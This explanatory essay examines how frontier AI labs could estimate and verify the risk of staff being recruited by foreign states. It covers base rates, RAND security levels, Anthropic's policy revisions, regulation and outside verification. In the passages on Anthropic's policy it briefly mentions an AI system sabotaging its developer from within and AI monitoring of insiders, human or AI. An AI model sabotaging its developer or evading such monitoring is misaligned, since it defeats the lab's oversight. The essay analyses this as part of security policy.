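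A lab that tried to avoid this problem by identifying the few risky individuals, instead of estimating a rate for everyone, could end up flagging mostly the wrong people. This happens even with a fairly accurate test when the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait, is very small.

The US National Research Council illustrated this in its 2003 review of the polygraph by calculating the results of the same test at two settings for a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies.

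| | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Set to spare most loyal staff | 2 | 39 | 8 |

In the first version, about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. An employer would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies, and would still miss two. In the second, about one in 20 of those who fail is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass, keep their jobs, and can cite the result.

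The same base-rate arithmetic applies to polygraphs, which are meant to detect lies about past conduct, and to simulated approaches, which test how someone reacts to an offer. Suppose one of a lab's 200 engineers would help a foreign state. A simulated approach catches such a person 80% of the time, but also fails 2% of the other engineers because they took a consulting call without thinking. The lab should expect about five people to fail, and the chance that any one of them would help a foreign state is about 17%. That is enough to justify talking to all five, but it is weak grounds for dismissing any of them.

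A second, independent kind of evidence can strengthen a suspicion. If an engineer fails a simulated approach and also opens a decoy file she had no reason to touch, suspicion is much more reasonable than after either event alone. But two tests of the same kind may both be wrong for the same reason, since an engineer who thinks paid calls are normal will accept both.

### Whether a test predicts anything

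A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. For recruitment, this means people who pass should be less likely than others to help a real foreign service later. RAND admitted that this was unclear for integrity tests.

An employer would find it very hard to check whether a test predicts who will be recruited. Suppose several labs together followed 5,000 tested employees for ten years, and one in 1,000 eventually helped a foreign state. The study would have at most five spies to learn from, and fewer if investigators missed any. If investigators caught two, and both had passed the test, the test might have been useless, or the two might have changed since taking it.

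People's circumstances change. An engineer who turns down money in March may have a sick parent by September, or have lost a promotion to someone she dislikes. If one in 20 staff goes through a crisis in a given year, ten of the 200 who passed are in a different position from when the lab tested them.

Once a few staff discover that a friendly consultant worked for a testing firm, others will learn to recognise the firm's style. A pass rate that rises over several rounds could therefore mean that staff have become harder to recruit, or just better at spotting the tester. A new script would help the lab distinguish between these explanations, but the lab could not then compare the results with earlier rounds.

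The third weakness is permanent because no acceptable test can use threats or a long friendship. Even if every employee passes, the lab learns only how they respond to milder approaches. It can't correct for this by adding a margin to its results, because someone who easily refuses money may still give in to a threat against her family.

### RAND's security levels

Labs and governments usually describe security against insiders by listing controls, without giving a probability. Many of them refer to the five security levels that RAND set out in its 2024 study of model weights. Each level describes the attackers that a lab's defences can probably stop:

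1. amateurs
2. professionals looking for an easy target
3. cybercrime groups and insiders
4. standard operations by the most capable cyber organisations, including many states' services
5. the top-priority operations of the most capable states

An insider who works for a state doesn't fit into one level, because she has the access of an insider at level 3 while her handlers may have the money, tools and patience of a state at level 5. A lab that meets level 3 has prepared for a disgruntled engineer acting alone, but not necessarily for one backed by an intelligence service.

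The levels also depend on expert judgement. RAND scored how feasible each kind of attack was by roughly averaging expert opinions, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. Only two of the 32 people it interviewed specialised in insider threats.

A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applied the same approach to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. It identified 44 routes of attack. The people consulted rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to the strongest states, whereas experts in the 2024 study had disagreed widely about how feasible the human routes were. The difference may arise because techniques are easier to pass on than weights. In both studies, "feasible" means that an attacker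 could carry out such an attack, not that these attacks happen often.

The measures for protecting insights become much more intrusive at the higher levels. Level 3 introduces a formal insider-threat programme, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most labs could reach this level within a recognisable corporate structure. Labs might need government help to reach levels 4 and 5, which include vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't recommend a particular level, and they accept that a lab might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

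### What Anthropic has said about insiders

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of changing its position. In October 2024 it listed the controls it planned for its next security standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). They included an insider-threat programme that would encourage staff to report risks, approval by several people before anyone could access the model weights, and attack simulations that included disloyal insiders. Anthropic also planned to use fake weights as decoys and to sweep its offices for listening devices. It described the list as non-binding.

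On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard in a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical essay, quotes the passage. The attackers in scope included criminal groups, corporate espionage teams, "internal employees" and states using broad, untargeted techniques. But Anthropic promised robust controls only against basic insider risk and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

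Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still reproduces. The standard was meant mainly to stop large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make weapons, and Anthropic thought these people were more likely to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards than to steal it. It added that the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" did not significantly affect the risk. The other danger it had in mind was an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which does not require stolen weights.

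This argument concerns the consequences of theft and gives no evidence about how likely staff are to be disloyal. It is reasonable if a state that stole the weights would keep them to itself, but weaker if the thief might publish or sell them, because a single theft could then give many people access to the unguarded model. The small number of capable employees is also less reassuring than it sounds, as the example of 200 engineers shows.

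Critics objected to how Anthropic made the change as well as to its substance. A post summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* accused the company of quietly weakening its policy, including its protection against insiders. Anthropic recorded the change on its public updates page and in the changelog, so "quietly" is only partly fair. But it called the change a minor revision, which understates the significance of excluding the employees best placed to steal a model.

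Later that month, Anthropic began applying ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 and described the security measures as protecting the weights against non-state threats. This claim was modest and fairly clear, but a reader who remembered only that Anthropic had raised its security level could easily have thought it was broader.

The company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, saying that it wanted to improve transparency and accountability (Anthropic (2026)).

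In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow the recommendations regardless of what competitors do, and it describes its own security targets as public goals rather than hard commitments.

For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. The matching industry recommendation is to take precautions against "opportunistic theft" of weights. The new text omits the earlier exclusion of state-compromised insiders but contains no commitment to stop them at this level. For models that could replace rare experts in designing new weapons, the industry recommendation rises to roughly RAND's level 4.

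The strictest recommendation applies once AI can do the work of all a lab's researchers or has dramatically sped up progress. Labs should then be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest access could not do much more catastrophic harm than they could without that access. The controls would have to cover everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic's plan for that stage is to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for "concerning behavior by insiders", whether human or AI. This could catch a recruited engineer who does something unusual, but it would not show how many engineers a recruiter could win over.

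The July revision also reduced the number of people who must see the company's full risk assessments. Anthropic had shared them unredacted with all staff who hold its regular internal clearance, and now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. It said some of the information was sensitive enough to need tighter control as the company grew. The change leaves fewer people worth recruiting for access to the assessments, but also fewer who could notice if the public version were misleading.

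### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the law

OpenAI has said less about insiders in public. According to Constantin, it told the Financial Times that it treats protecting its technology, data and people as "a matter of national importance". That statement expresses a priority and can't be tested.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. One element is security for model weights, which it describes as measures to keep "unauthorized actors" from reaching them. That wording fits hackers better than recruited staff, because an engineer who copies weights for a foreign intelligence service may have been authorized to access them. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework ties its security recommendations to RAND's security levels,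 so readers have to consult RAND to see how far the recommendations cover insiders.

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to state which attackers, including insiders, their security is meant to stop. They also agree to run background checks on people who could reach unreleased model weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might write the document that the chapter calls for, with placeholders for the company to fill in. A lab could complete such a document without knowing whether any of its staff would resist a recruiter.

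California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish security measures that address unauthorised transfer of unreleased weights by both insiders and outsiders. Anthropic's published compliance framework covers how it protects its weights. The Act holds companies to what they publish, so they have a reason to promise only what they can deliver. It does not require them to estimate how likely their staff are to be recruited, and it counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury.

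### A former researcher's 90%

Some people put a number on the risk. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher whose resignation from Anthropic became national news in September 2026, is 90% sure that Chinese spies work at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Pearl (2026), in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, reports that Coxon left before any of his shares vested and so does not stand to profit if his statements raise Anthropic's value. That removes one motive for exaggerating. It also means he was not at the company for long, and working at a lab does not give someone access to its counterintelligence files, so his figure is an opinion.

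The estimate may still be right, and it is less extreme than it sounds. If the two labs employed 10,000 people between them, a rate of about one spy per 4,300 employees would give a 90% chance of at least one spy. A sceptic who put the rate at one in 100,000 would get a chance of just under 10%. No public evidence can show which rate is closer to the truth, so both the confident estimate and the sceptical one rest on a guess about *p*.

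### Whether to assume compromise

One alternative to measuring the risk is to assume that a hostile state already has somebody inside. Arnold (2025), a political scientist, comes close to this view in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. He argues that Chinese intelligence is very likely targeting American labs and that catching spies after they get in is not good enough. He cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which judged that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important secrets, including model weights. For the riskiest models, he wants federal vetting, security clearances and continuous training for staff.

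The arithmetic supports designing controls around the assumption. A lab that can't rule out a 95% chance of a failure would be foolish to build defences that work only if everyone is loyal. Making the assumption also avoids putting employees through tests that would not settle the question.

But "assume compromise" doesn't specify how much compromise to assume. Controls that stop one disloyal engineer may fail against two who cooperate, and controls that would stop ten might make research impossible. Applying the assumption to people instead of systems can also lead managers to suspect anyone with relatives in China.

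The opposing view is that a lab can compare its options without knowing the absolute risk. For example, the lab could choose among three rules for letting the same 200 engineers copy the weights. The first lets any engineer do it alone, the second lets any two do it together, and the third requires the two to be on the same team of ten. The table gives the chance that enough people would yield to defeat each rule if a recruiter approached everyone.

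| Chance that each person yields | One person alone | Any two people | Two in the same team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 63% | 26% | 2% |
| 2% | 98% | 91% | 28% |

The lab doesn't know which row describes its staff, but the team rule is the safest in every row. The table doesn't account for a recruited engineer tricking a loyal colleague into approving the copy, so the rule's real benefit would be smaller than the table shows.

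Common events are also much easier to compare than rare ones. Suppose that none of 200 engineers at one lab accepts a fake recruiter's offer and three of 200 accept at another. If staff at the two labs were equally susceptible, a gap that large would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time. But if staff at the first lab report 120 of 200 harmless test messages and staff at the second report 80, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. A lab can detect changes within a year or two in its reporting rate, the number of people with access and the time it takes to notice an assumed insider.

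A higher reporting rate for test emails probably means that staff are more alert, but nobody has shown that it makes them less likely to give in to a threat. A lab that rewarded managers for the rate could also raise it without becoming any safer, for instance by sending emails that are easier to spot. Better statistics can't fix these problems. Comparisons between labs are most useful when an outsider chooses the emails and sends the same ones to every lab.

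The two positions conflict less in practice than in theory, because a lab can design its controls to withstand a disloyal insider and still use the indicators to see whether those controls, and its support for staff, are improving.

### What an outside verifier could state

Anthropic's policy already provides for some outside review. About once a year, a third party is to review whether the company followed its main procedures, though Anthropic specifies that this review does not cover outcomes. Outside experts must also review its risk reports if a model has reached the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. These experts must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff. The policy calls for experience in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, so a review of insider risk would need people with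 a different background.

A verifier with access to a lab's systems and records could support quite specific statements.

| What the verifier checks | What it could state | What it could not state |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions and access logs | On 1 March, 43 people could copy the weights with a colleague's approval, and nobody could do it alone | That all 43 are loyal |
| An assumed-insider test | A tester with a researcher's account removed 2% of a dummy file before security staff noticed on the ninth day | That a real researcher would do no better |
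| Harmless test contacts | Staff reported 31 of 100 messages, so the true rate for such messages is roughly 22% to 41% | How many threats staff report |
| Records of reported approaches | The lab answered each report within a day and dismissed nobody for reporting | How many approaches went unreported |
| Vetting files | The lab ran the same checks on everyone with the same access | That the checks would find a spy |
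| Simulated approaches | None of 200 people accepted this offer, so up to 1.5% might accept a similar one | The chance that a state could recruit somebody |

The verifier should also compare the lab's conduct with its published promises. If a lab has said publicly that several people must approve access to weights, the verifier can look for accounts that bypass the rule. The title of the critical essay about Anthropic's security commitments includes "probably" because outsiders could argue only from the wording of the policy. Someone with access to the systems could check much of that argument directly.

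Each statement needs a date, the roles it covers, the method and the range of uncertainty. Without the date, a lab could keep citing a result long after it had doubled the number of people with access. A verifier should also report which tests the lab refused and whether the lab or the verifier chose the employees to be tested. It should not certify that a lab's staff can't be recruited or coerced, however good the results are.

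Publishing the full findings would help recruiters by showing them which roles can copy the weights and how long an intruder goes unnoticed. The verifier could instead give the full findings to the lab's board and a government agency, and publish only whether the lab met a standard it had announced beforehand. The verifier's employees would then have a list of the lab's weakest points, so a foreign service would have good reason to recruit them too. The lab should keep the detailed records on its own premises and apply the same access rules to the verifier's staff as to its engineers.
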